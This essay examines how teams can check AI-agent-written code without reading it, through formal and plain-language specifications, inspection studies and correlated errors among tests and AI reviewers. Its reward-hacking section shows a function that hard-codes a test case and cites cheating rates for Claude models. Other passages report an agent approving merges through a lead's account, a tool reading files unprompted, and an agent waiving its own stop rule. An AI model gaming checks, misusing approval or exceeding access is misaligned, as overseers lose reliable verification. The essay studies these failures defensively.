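Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested a task closer to approving a specification. They asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study were also better at recognizing correct AI-written assertions than incorrect ones.

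These results don't measure how often people would catch errors in specifications of ordinary code. The Dafny version of `split` doesn't involve the order of events, and many programmers could probably follow it after a short introduction. But the results give little reason to assume that people will notice a missing line. Hickey plans to test how well engineers and AI models understand five specifications in different notations, with a deliberately wrong clause in one version to catch readers who answer from memory.

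### Testing a specification before approving it

People don't have to find every flaw in a specification by reading it. Ma and colleagues and Hickey describe automatic checks that can expose many of them first. For `split`, these could be:

| Check | Example | Flaw it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The specification excludes a known faulty program | The version that returns 33, 33 and 33 for 100 cents | A missing rule about the sum |
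| It excludes programs with small planted faults | A version that charges two extra cents instead of one | Postconditions that are too loose |
| It accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | 34, 33 and 33 passes, but 0, 0 and 0 fails | Postconditions that are too loose or too strict |
| At least one input meets the precondition | 100 cents and three people | Conditions that contradict each other |

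The last check is necessary because a proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition. If the precondition requires a total that is both positive and negative, no input meets it, and an agent can prove any program correct.

To check that a specification excludes a faulty program, a team can run the program on a specific input, such as 100 cents to be split among three people, and check the postconditions on its output. If a postcondition fails, that proves the program violates the specification. A failed proof is weaker evidence. If someone plants a fault and the old proof stops working, the specification may exclude the fault, or the proof may just have depended on how the code was written. An agent may also fail to find a new proof, but agents fail to prove many correct programs.

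A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program could meet a given specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they don't help with specifications that are too weak, because those are easy to satisfy.

The agent must also be unable to change the specification while it works on the proof, and the checker must reject unapproved assumptions. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so a system that allowed it could accept a program with nothing proved about it.

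Hickey, Kleppmann and de Moura all suggest having AI translate specifications into plain language. Kleppmann calls the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. But even a perfect translation of a weak specification may sound complete. If the specification of `split` lacked the line about the sum, its translation would be "each person gets one share, and no two shares differ by more than a cent". Many readers would assume that the shares add up to the bill. As with property-based tests, the gap would be easier to see if readers were shown a wrong result that the rules allow, such as three people owing nothing on a bill of 100 cents.

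## Reviewing the written specification before the code exists

Reviewers must be able to read logic to approve a formal specification. A less demanding proposal is to write the specification in ordinary language. People review the requirements, acceptance criteria and plan before the agent writes any code, and they don't read the code afterward. If the program is wrong, they correct the specification and have an agent generate the program again.

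Programmers call this spec-driven development, and GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec are tools for it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all first added in 2025 or later. A single account that generates apps owns 13,749 of those repositories, but the practice has still spread fast.

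### From a request to a checked program

Suppose the restaurant asks for a function that will "divide the bill equally to the cent". Three people can't split 100 cents equally in whole cents, so the agent has to guess which part of the request to give up. The faulty `split` keeps the shares equal and loses a cent. The request also leaves open who pays the spare cent, how refunds work, and what happens when n is zero.

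In spec-driven development, people are supposed to settle such questions before the agent starts coding. The agent asks about the request and drafts a specification, which describes the purpose of the change, the expected behavior and anything out of scope. It also lists acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished program must meet. For `split`, they might be:

| Open question | Acceptance criterion |
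|---|---|
| Must the shares add up to the bill? | The shares always add up to the total |
| Who pays the spare cents? | The first people on the list pay one cent more, so 100 cents for three people gives 34, 33, 33 |
| How do refunds work? | The first people on the list get one cent more back, so −100 cents gives −34, −33, −33 |
| What if n is zero? | The program reports an error and charges nobody |

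A person corrects the draft and approves it. The agent then writes a plan and a list of small tasks, which the person may also have to approve, before it generates the code. Tests or a second agent then check the program against each criterion and report any that it fails.

These criteria are easy to turn into tests, and the first two would catch the faulty `split`. The refund criterion would also reject the Python version we have treated as correct so far, because that version gives the extra cent to the last person, although nobody had decided that it should.

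The human reviewer approves or rejects the specification. They can reject the code only if they see the results of the final check before the merge.

### The case for approving intent

Ankit Jain, who runs Aviator, a company that sells tools to engineering teams, states the proposal most strongly in *How to Kill the Code Review*. Jain argues that people can no longer read all the code and should stop trying. Before approving work, they should ask, "Are we solving the right problem with the right constraints?" A 500-line diff is a poor place to ask that, because the agent has already built its answer. Fagan's estimate that errors cost 10 to 100 times more to repair late in a project supports asking early.

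In addition to the specification, Jain recommends automatic tests based on it, strict limits on which files an agent can edit, and another agent that tries to break the result. A person would still review changes to login code or database structure.

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, goes further and treats the code as disposable. He had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, and Claude Code turned it into a working Python program. He then gave the same specification to the new program, which produced another version of itself. If s is the specification and F is the process of generating a program from it, then

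agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus concludes that reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of the code, since an agent can regenerate the code at any time. His experiment supports the claim about regeneration better than it supports the recommendation. It doesn't show that reviewing the specification would have been enough, because he checked both programs against the specification by hand.

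Two programs generated from the same specification can also differ in anything it leaves open. Monperrus suggests using this as a test. A team gives the specification to two independent models, and any difference in the programs' behavior reveals an ambiguity. But the test fails if the models make the same guess. If 95% of generated programs charge the spare cent to the first person and the rest charge it to the last, the chance that two programs differ is

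1 − 0.95² − 0.05² = 9.5%

With ten programs, the chance of seeing a difference rises to about 40%.

Another argument for the proposal is that programmers already depend on code they haven't read. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that people rarely audit the libraries they install and instead rely on a short description and a few function signatures. However, a popular library has thousands of other users who will run into its faults, and code generated for one restaurant doesn't.

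One reader of Jain's essay objected that a full specification is harder to write than the code, just as mathematics is tedious to write out in words. Jain replies in Aviator's *I said code review was dead* that a specification can be as simple as an ordinary requirements document or a ticket, and that AI can help write it. Such specifications take less work, but the restaurant's unassigned cent resulted from a one-line ticket.

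### A million lines without hand-written code

The largest example comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and let agents write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the program had about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. The engineers could review changes but didn't have to, and agents gradually took over almost all of the reviewing.

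The engineers set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. At first, they put all their guidance for the agents into one big file, which crowded out the task and soon filled with outdated rules. They replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. Automatic checks keep these documents linked and up to date, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code.

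Monperrus cites this project as an industrial-scale case of code that a team can regenerate from its specification. Lopopolo's account doesn't show that the team could do this. The team treated the documents as its "system of record", but it kept the code and repaired it. Engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code until they had agents do this continuously in small changes.

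The project shows that a few people can direct agents to build a large program that hundreds of colleagues use. Lopopolo gives no defect rates, so we can't tell how many bad changes got through. The program was also an internal beta, for which quick corrections were less of a burden than waiting for review. Lopopolo adds that nobody knows yet how well the structure of such a program will hold up over several years.

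### Two days of writing and six minutes of checking

Aviator tried the method on one feature. Its team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification of the feature's scope, acceptance criteria and edge cases. An agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code, and a second agent checked the code against the 65 criteria in six minutes. The code met 60, failed four and partly met one. According to Aviator, reviewing the specification also caught problems that would otherwise have meant redoing the whole feature.

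Reading 6,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 30 hours. Aviator doesn't report how many people worked on the specification, but two people working on it full-time for two days would have needed about as long, so the method may have moved the team's effort earlier without reducing it much.

This is a single case from a company that sells tools for this way of working, with no comparison to ordinary review. Aviator also doesn't report whether anyone confirmed the 60 passes. If the second agent caught 54.5% of violations, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with wrong patches in the Django experiment, its five findings would suggest about nine violations in total, four of them among the criteria it passed. The tasks are too different for this to be an estimate, but it shows why the second agent's accuracy matters.

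*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) summarizes a similar case, a refactoring in a codebase of 717,725 lines in which no person reviewed the generated code. The agent revised its specification in 14 rounds and checked the code against it in another 17. These rounds fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program, though the count doesn't show how many remained.

### How many faults people find in requirements

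If people approve specifications instead of code, it matters how well they spot faults in them. Researchers studied this long before coding agents existed, using the requirements documents that companies wrote at the start of a project. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested several ways of reading such documents, with graduate students as the reviewers. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

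The developers worked in teams of three and had two hours to read each document before a meeting. Some teams read however they liked, and others used a general checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a procedure for finding one kind of fault, such as missing or ambiguous functions. Porter and Votta call these procedures scenarios. The researchers planted no faults in either document. The one describing a water-level monitoring system contained 42 known faults, and the one describing a car's cruise control contained 26.

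| Way of reading | Faults found, water levels | Faults found, cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Free reading | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% |

Each percentage is the average of only two teams, so the differences between documents mean little. But no method found even half of the known faults on average, and any faults the researchers missed would lower the rates further. If a team has a 43% chance of finding each fault and a specification has three faults, the team will miss at least one 92% of the time. Meetings didn't help either, because teams found 5.0% of the faults for the first time in a meeting but failed to report another 6.7% that a member had already found.

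The documents were 24 and 31 pages long, so each developer had to read 12 to 16 pages an hour. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best speed for inspections at about one page an hour. The notation was also unfamiliar to the developers. People might do better with a short specification in plain English for a program they know well.

Omissions are probably the hardest faults to notice, since there is no wrong sentence to spot. Porter and Votta's averages combine omissions with other faults, so they don't show how much harder omissions are to find. One remedy is perspective-based reading, which Basili, Green and colleagues applied to requirements documents. Each reviewer takes a role, such as tester, developer or user. Someone reading the restaurant's request as a tester would try to write down the expected result for a refund or for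 zero people, and find that the request doesn't specify it.

*On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews (2017)* lists several experiments in which this kind of reading beat checklists on requirements. But the two methods found similar shares of defects, 69% and 70%, in an experiment on design diagrams cited in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026). In that paper's own experiment with 38 students, those who scored high on both working memory and mental rotation detected problems less accurately when diagrams were added to the written requirements.

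### What developers do with plans and specifications

Experienced developers steer agents through written plans. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design of their program through a plan they had written themselves or worked out with an agent. Two of these plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers using them never let an agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all participants was 1.8 steps per prompt.

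Nine of the 13 still read every change carefully, so most of them used the plan in addition to code review. Three others, all working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code and instead watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. In the survey, 28 developers considered agents suitable for following a well-defined plan and only 2 considered them unsuitable. For making high-level plans, 13 considered them suitable and 23 unsuitable. These results support having people make the plan, although the agents in the study are now more than a year old.

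Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 people who practice spec-driven development, eight of whom had built tools for it. Agents usually drafted the specifications. Nearly all participants relied on agent-written tests to check the code, and only some also read it. Most of those who hadn't built tools read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. People who read them in full typically worked in organizations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together.

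Public projects show little sign of such teamwork. In 266 active repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. Some discussion probably took place elsewhere, but human review of specifications may already be declining in the same way as human review of code.

Agents write some specifications with almost no human input. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects built with agents, and in six of them an agent had committed every specification. One student's entire instruction was "you can write the spec". Across the projects, only 39% of added lines came from edits linked to an existing specification, so someone who approved every specification would still have had no say over most of the added code.

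### Specifications that are too long to read

Monperrus recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, and thinks an engineer can read and audit his own 926-word specification in less than five minutes. At one 500-word page an hour, a proper inspection would take almost two hours. A specification of about 34,900 words that he mentions, from the company StrongDM, would take about 70 hours at that speed.

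Ordinary projects are already well over his limit. Agarwal and colleagues found a median of 19 specifications per repository, with a median length of 673 words, or nearly 13,000 words for a typical project. They estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain implementation details, often the names of classes, functions or files, even though the guidance for the two most popular tools is to leave such details out. Several interviewees found long agent-written specifications hard to read. People who stopped reading code because there was too much of it may find that there is too much specification to read as well.

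Reviewers may not need to read the whole specification. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria, and treat the rest as background for the agent. Most participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't describe verification as a challenge. This is only an association, and these participants may have had easier projects.

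Selective reading works only if every important decision is in the part that people read. If the agent put "round refunds toward zero" in its implementation notes, the approver could miss it, and the customers would be a cent short on a one-dollar refund.

### When the code and the specification drift apart

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two problems, using the example of a specification that requires users to log in again after 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60 minutes by mistake, the code doesn't follow the specification. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and nobody updates the document, the specification is out of date. Most interviewees had seen code and specifications diverge. An automatic check can reveal the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

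Outdated specifications are especially dangerous for a team that treats its code as disposable. If someone fixes an urgent bug directly in the code without updating the specification, the bug may return when an agent next regenerates the program. Regeneration can also change behavior that users rely on but the specification never mentioned.

A team can reduce this risk by keeping one current specification for each feature and requiring every change in behavior to update it. OpenSpec supports this by merging the specification of each finished change into a lasting one. But people tend to skip the specification for small changes and urgent repairs. One interviewee also reported that a command for comparing code with its specification worked about half the time.

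Agents also don't follow every written instruction, though clear ones help a lot. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which an agent never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what was out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't. They also cite a benchmark that sets constraints such as which files to change and which tests to run. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks. Approving a good specification therefore doesn't remove the need to check what the agent built.

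### Deciding whether a criterion is met

A test can check whether `split` returns 34, 33 and 33. A criterion such as "the bill is divided fairly" needs a judge, which in practice is often another AI model. A vaguer criterion leaves more of the decision to that judge, which could reasonably accept the faulty result of 33, 33 and 33 because the shares are equal. As Agarwal and colleagues note, an ambiguous requirement allows several different programs, so an agent may find that any of them complies.

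Abdo and Brom studied what happens when an agent enforces the rules of its own work. In their workflow, the user has to approve the specification, the plan and the task list in turn. Another agent reviews each document for defects. In 15 of the 20 documents whose first reviews the researchers could examine, it reported at least one defect serious enough to block approval. A coordinating agent then hands out the tasks. After each group of tasks, it checks for files that shouldn't have changed and is supposed to stop if it finds any. It recorded unexpected changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four, and it let some other changes pass as harmless. Many of the changes came from requests users made along the way, so most were probably not dangerous, but the agent was deciding for itself when the rule applied.

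Jain proposes that, before the code exists, agents use the specification to write programs that will check the result, instead of asking an agent whether the code works. This suits any criterion with a definite right answer. An approver could send back every criterion that lacks an example or a test, except the few that depend on taste, which a person would judge by using the program.

A person also has to give the approval. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that had started requiring approval from someone other than the author. Of the 263 merges that followed, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In Abdo and Brom's own workflow, the agent marks a document as approved after the user agrees to it in the chat, so an agent that misread a reply could approve a document the user hadn't agreed to. Requiring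 approval from a separate account that the agent can't use would prevent this.

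## Whether the checks are independent of the agent

Every proposal so far relies on a check that flags incorrect code. Teams that stop reading most of their code will usually combine several checks, such as tests and an AI reviewer, so that one catches what another misses. This works only if the checks don't all miss the same defects.

Suppose two checks each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, together they miss 30% × 30% = 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, the second check adds nothing and they still miss 30%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between:

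share both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. For two checks that each miss 30%, the formula gives 9% + 21% × ρ.

How closely a checker's errors correlate with the agent's also matters, because the checker has to catch the faults that the agent makes. If the agent and an AI reviewer both think that dividing a bill equally means charging everyone the same amount, the reviewer will approve the faulty `split` function, even if it finds many bugs in other people's programs. Its detection rate on other people's code can therefore be higher than its rate on the agent's code.

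Adding more checks doesn't remove a shared mistake. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes a simple model of this. Applied to code, every check misses the same share c of defects, and each check independently misses a share a of the rest. With k checks, the share that all of them miss is

c + (1 − c) × a^k

If c is 10% and a is 22%, each check misses 30% on its own:

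| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 10% of defects fool every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the correlation between any two checks is only 0.26. But Chen proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a larger group fails together, so a team has to count those joint failures directly.

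### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The method is most reliable if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether they do.

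Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

The versions were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

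The shared mistakes were mostly in difficult parts of the problem, where programmers who never spoke to each other went wrong at the same step. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer did this by calculating an angle but checked for only one of the two values that indicate a line, 0 and 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the shared mistakes to the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

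The experiment covered one problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faults were in two rules about circles. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the rules called for the smallest circle that contains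 them.

Using different agent systems did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from different systems, such as Claude Code and Gemini. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But more than half of all the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which two better programs can easily outvote. About 68% of the groups of three never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs each, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share. Monperrus's proposal for code review is stricter because a single objecting agent would block a change, but it would still fail when every agent makes the same mistake.

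### What AI models get wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two AI models both answer a question incorrectly, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Choosing the most accurate models as reviewers may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

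*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts the average correlation ρ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), while the expected number for independent judges is fewer than one.

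Neither study involved code. Chen tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, and all 18 failed the same five (7.9%). With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. Even a perfect method of choosing among the 18 models' answers could have solved at most 92.1% of the problems, compared with 82.5% for the best single model. These models were writing code, and their errors might overlap less when they review it.

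A common remedy is to use a reviewer from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true, reading the judgments from the models' internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the judgments another way.

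By the formula, if two checks each miss 30%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one check with one that misses only 20% reduces that share to 12.6%. A team choosing a second reviewer should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who made it.

In the Django experiment, Claude Opus 5.5's reviews that relied on its memory of the official fix accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for its other reviews. Shen and colleagues note that harder patches could explain the difference. Three Claude models, each run at three levels of effort, also reviewed two wrong patches that had been left out of the main sample by mistake. All 18 reviews approved them. Extra reviews from similar models would probably not have caught these patches, just as merging five reviews added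 little in CRBugBench.

### Rules that the reviewer doesn't know

Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself, and tested this claim in three small experiments. Every experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug each. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran scenarios, which are examples of required behavior that a computer can run as tests.

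The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, but this is weak evidence because whoever wrote the scenarios knew what the bugs were, which a team writing scenarios for real code wouldn't know. The reviewers' results are more informative.

The first experiment used five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap year rule. Claude found all of them in every review, even though it had also written the code. Evidently, a reviewer can find ordinary bugs in code written by the same model.

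In the second experiment, the bugs broke professional conventions. Claude found three of them every time and a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimates interest rates between two known rates. The function drew a straight line between the rates, while the market convention uses logarithms. In an earlier attempt, comments in the functions stated the conventions, so the reviewer could check the code against the comments. Zietsman removed those comments and started again.

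The third experiment used four reviewers and more obscure rules:

| Rule that the function broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When a "gas day" begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
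| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function used the jet reserve for piston aircraft and vice versa. Claude gave the swapped values as the official rule in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. A different model can therefore help when it happens to have learned the rule. But none of the four models had learned that codes for external causes, such as accidents, can't be a patient's main diagnosis.

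The exact counts mean little. Zietsman chose the bugs to test this argument, and two of the four reviewers ran on Anthropic models. Small clues also affected the counts. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five reviews until Zietsman deleted an unused line of code that hinted at it. No reviewer in the third experiment had the relevant rule in writing, and one that did would probably have done much better.

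Still, no model can know a policy that nobody has written down. If the restaurant has an unwritten policy that the person who booked the table pays the extra cent, the author agent will guess who pays, and a reviewer from any company may find the guess reasonable.

### Tests written from faulty code

A test can inherit a fault from the code it is meant to check. Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024). They gave 11 models descriptions of short programming exercises, together with either correct or faulty code, and asked them to write tests.

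Of the tests written from correct code, 73.9% expected the right output, compared with 47.1% of those written from faulty code. Tests written from faulty code also caught fewer bugs in a separate set of faulty programs, 38.1% compared with 47.4%. In 41 tasks from real projects, models that saw the code without a description detected 13.5% of bugs when that code was correct and 7.1% when it was faulty.

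About 72% of the tests written from the description alone were right, almost as many as when correct code was provided. A team can therefore remedy the problem with little effort by having one agent write the tests from the requirements before any code exists.

Huang and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between tests based on correct code and tests based on faulty code was 8.5 percentage points when the model had written the code, compared with 17.1 when the code came from elsewhere. This doesn't support the simplest worry about correlated errors, that agents are especially bad at testing their own work. Holloway and colleagues had several models take turns writing property-based tests, and similarly found that bias toward a model's own code did not explain how many programs failed. But the models that Huang and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps could be quite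 different now.

### Passing the check without doing the task

So far, agent and check have shared mistakes by accident. An agent can also pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Suppose that the tests for `split` divide 90 and 100 cents among three people, and the agent can read them. This version passes both:

```
def split(total, n):
    if (total, n) == (100, 3):
        return [34, 33, 33]
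    return [total // n] * n
```

The code still loses a cent when it splits a bill of 101 cents between two people. The agent could also edit the test to allow shares that add up to less than the total. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training rewards a model for passing checks.

An agent that games the checks lowers their detection rate even if the checks stay the same. Suppose an agent submits 100 bad changes and the tests catch 70. The agent then repairs 56 properly and gets the other 14 past the tests without fixing the fault. Now 44 bad changes merge instead of 30, and the detection rate drops from 70% to 56%. The tests don't detect the surviving faults, so running them again won't help.

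Laboratories measure how often models cheat by giving them tasks they can't complete honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% when discouraged. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated less when the prompt discouraged it (3.8% instead of 13.3%), but Opus 4.6 cheated more (31.6% instead of 24.0%).

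These rates probably overstate cheating in everyday work, because most tasks have an honest solution. They are most relevant when an agent is stuck, such as when two requirements contradict each other. They also show that telling an agent not to cheat is an unreliable safeguard.

Restricting the agent's access is more dependable. The final tests should run under a separate account, on files that the agent cannot read or change. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini's command-line tool opened the specification files on the computer before answering, though nobody had told it to look there. Zietsman had to repeat its reviews in a sandbox that blocked access to those files.

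Hidden tests lose some of their value if the agent learns the result after every attempt, since it can keep adjusting the code until they pass. Property-based tests are harder to exploit this way because they can generate new inputs each time. The version of `split` above would fail such a test almost at once. The agent can still exploit a rule missing from the tests, just as it can satisfy a weak formal specification with a program that does the wrong thing.

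### When a check fails silently

Several of the many checks on the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied stopped providing useful evidence, and at first no one noticed. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's conversation. The operator then tried the change on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. This worked well for pages and workflows that the operator could see and try out.

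The failures were in parts the operator couldn't see. The backup monitors, for example, measured a proxy that usually accompanies the desired outcome but doesn't guarantee it. A better check restores a backup and compares it with the original data.

An audit also stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report's pass rate counted only checks that had returned a result. If 20 checks run and 3 fail, the pass rate is 85%. If those 3 crash before they report anything, the same calculation gives 17 out of 17, or 100%, so the broken checks make the platform look healthier.

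In the most serious incident, a monitor flagged legitimate, long-running work as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

Simple rules would have prevented much of this. A team can keep a fixed list of the checks that should run and count any missing or empty result as a failure. It can also let monitors raise alarms but not start repairs that could do damage, so that a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time instead of causing an outage.

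Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four outside lists of security concerns and legal requirements, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). That coverage doesn't show that the checks worked, and the monitors are a good reason not to assume they did. The study also covers only one platform, whose operator helped create the checks and supplied much of the account. But the failures appear in the project's records and don't depend on the operator's judgment.

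### Measuring and reducing the overlap

A team can measure how much its checks overlap by planting faults. Suppose it plants 100 and two checks each miss 30. If 9 of the missed faults are the same, the checks work about as well together as independent ones would. If 25 are the same, the second check catches only 5 faults that the first one missed. Mutation testing plants faults by making small, automatic edits, but an agent's misunderstandings are rarely that simple, so it is better to plant mistakes that the team's agents have already made. The healthcare operator recreated known failures to see whether the relevant tests would fail, and told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes."

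Gorbett and colleagues detect errors that AI models share without needing to know the right answers. They show each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do so share an error. A team could adapt this for AI reviewers by showing them two versions of a function that can't both meet the specification. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both reviewers reject the right version and accept the wrong one.

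The most independent source of information is usually a person who states what the program must do before seeing the agent's work. In every later check, the code can then be compared with something that didn't come from the agent. Approving a specification that the agent drafted gives weaker protection, because the draft may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Writing a few examples of the expected behavior before reading the draft takes minutes and makes such a misunderstanding easier to spot.

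People also make correlated mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found, and someone who forgets about refunds will leave them out of the rules. An AI model can help by listing cases the rules don't cover. A model from another company is more useful for this than as one more vote on finished code, because a single good case can expose a gap even if most of the others it lists are useless. The healthcare operator did something similar for difficult decisions, asking models from several companies the same question without showing them one another's answers, then weighing their reasons before deciding.

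## What reading the code provides that checks do not

Even a check that shares none of the agent's mistakes can only compare the code with something else, such as a rule, a reference program or a specification. A person who reads the code can object to a fault that nobody had thought to rule out. That person also learns how part of the program works. Programmers disagree about how much a team loses without that knowledge, and about whether code review was ever a good way to get it.

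### Whether review was the right place to learn

In August 2026, Brian Houck, who researches developer productivity at the company DX, warned companies against automating code review as if its only purpose were to find defects. Teams also use it to share knowledge, build collective ownership of the code, and show junior engineers how experienced ones think. Houck and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, debated this on a panel and then in writing.

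Houck doesn't want people to read everything. Developers in his earlier research wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, slightly less than Google's engineers were spending in 2018. He approves of RADAR, a system at Meta that automates the review of low- and medium-risk changes and sends the rest to people. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, of which over 331,000 merged. These were reverted about a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. The comparison favors RADAR because the riskiest changes are all in the other group. RADAR's developers also warn that engineers could pass on less knowledge as automated review expands.

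Laycock (2026) replied in September with *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. She agrees that teams need shared knowledge but asks why they wait for code review to get it. By then, someone has already built one solution, so it is late to discuss others. A junior engineer learns more from working beside an experienced one than from reading the finished code. A team can settle the design at a whiteboard before anyone instructs an agent, then turn the important constraints into fitness functions, which are automatic checks on a program's structure. For example, a check might fail if the menu pages start reading payment data directly.

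Laycock would still have people review exceptional changes, such as a new architecture, a change that crosses a security boundary, or anything the team isn't confident about. She opposes replacing the human reviewer with an AI while keeping the rest of the process, which she calls "automating the ceremony".

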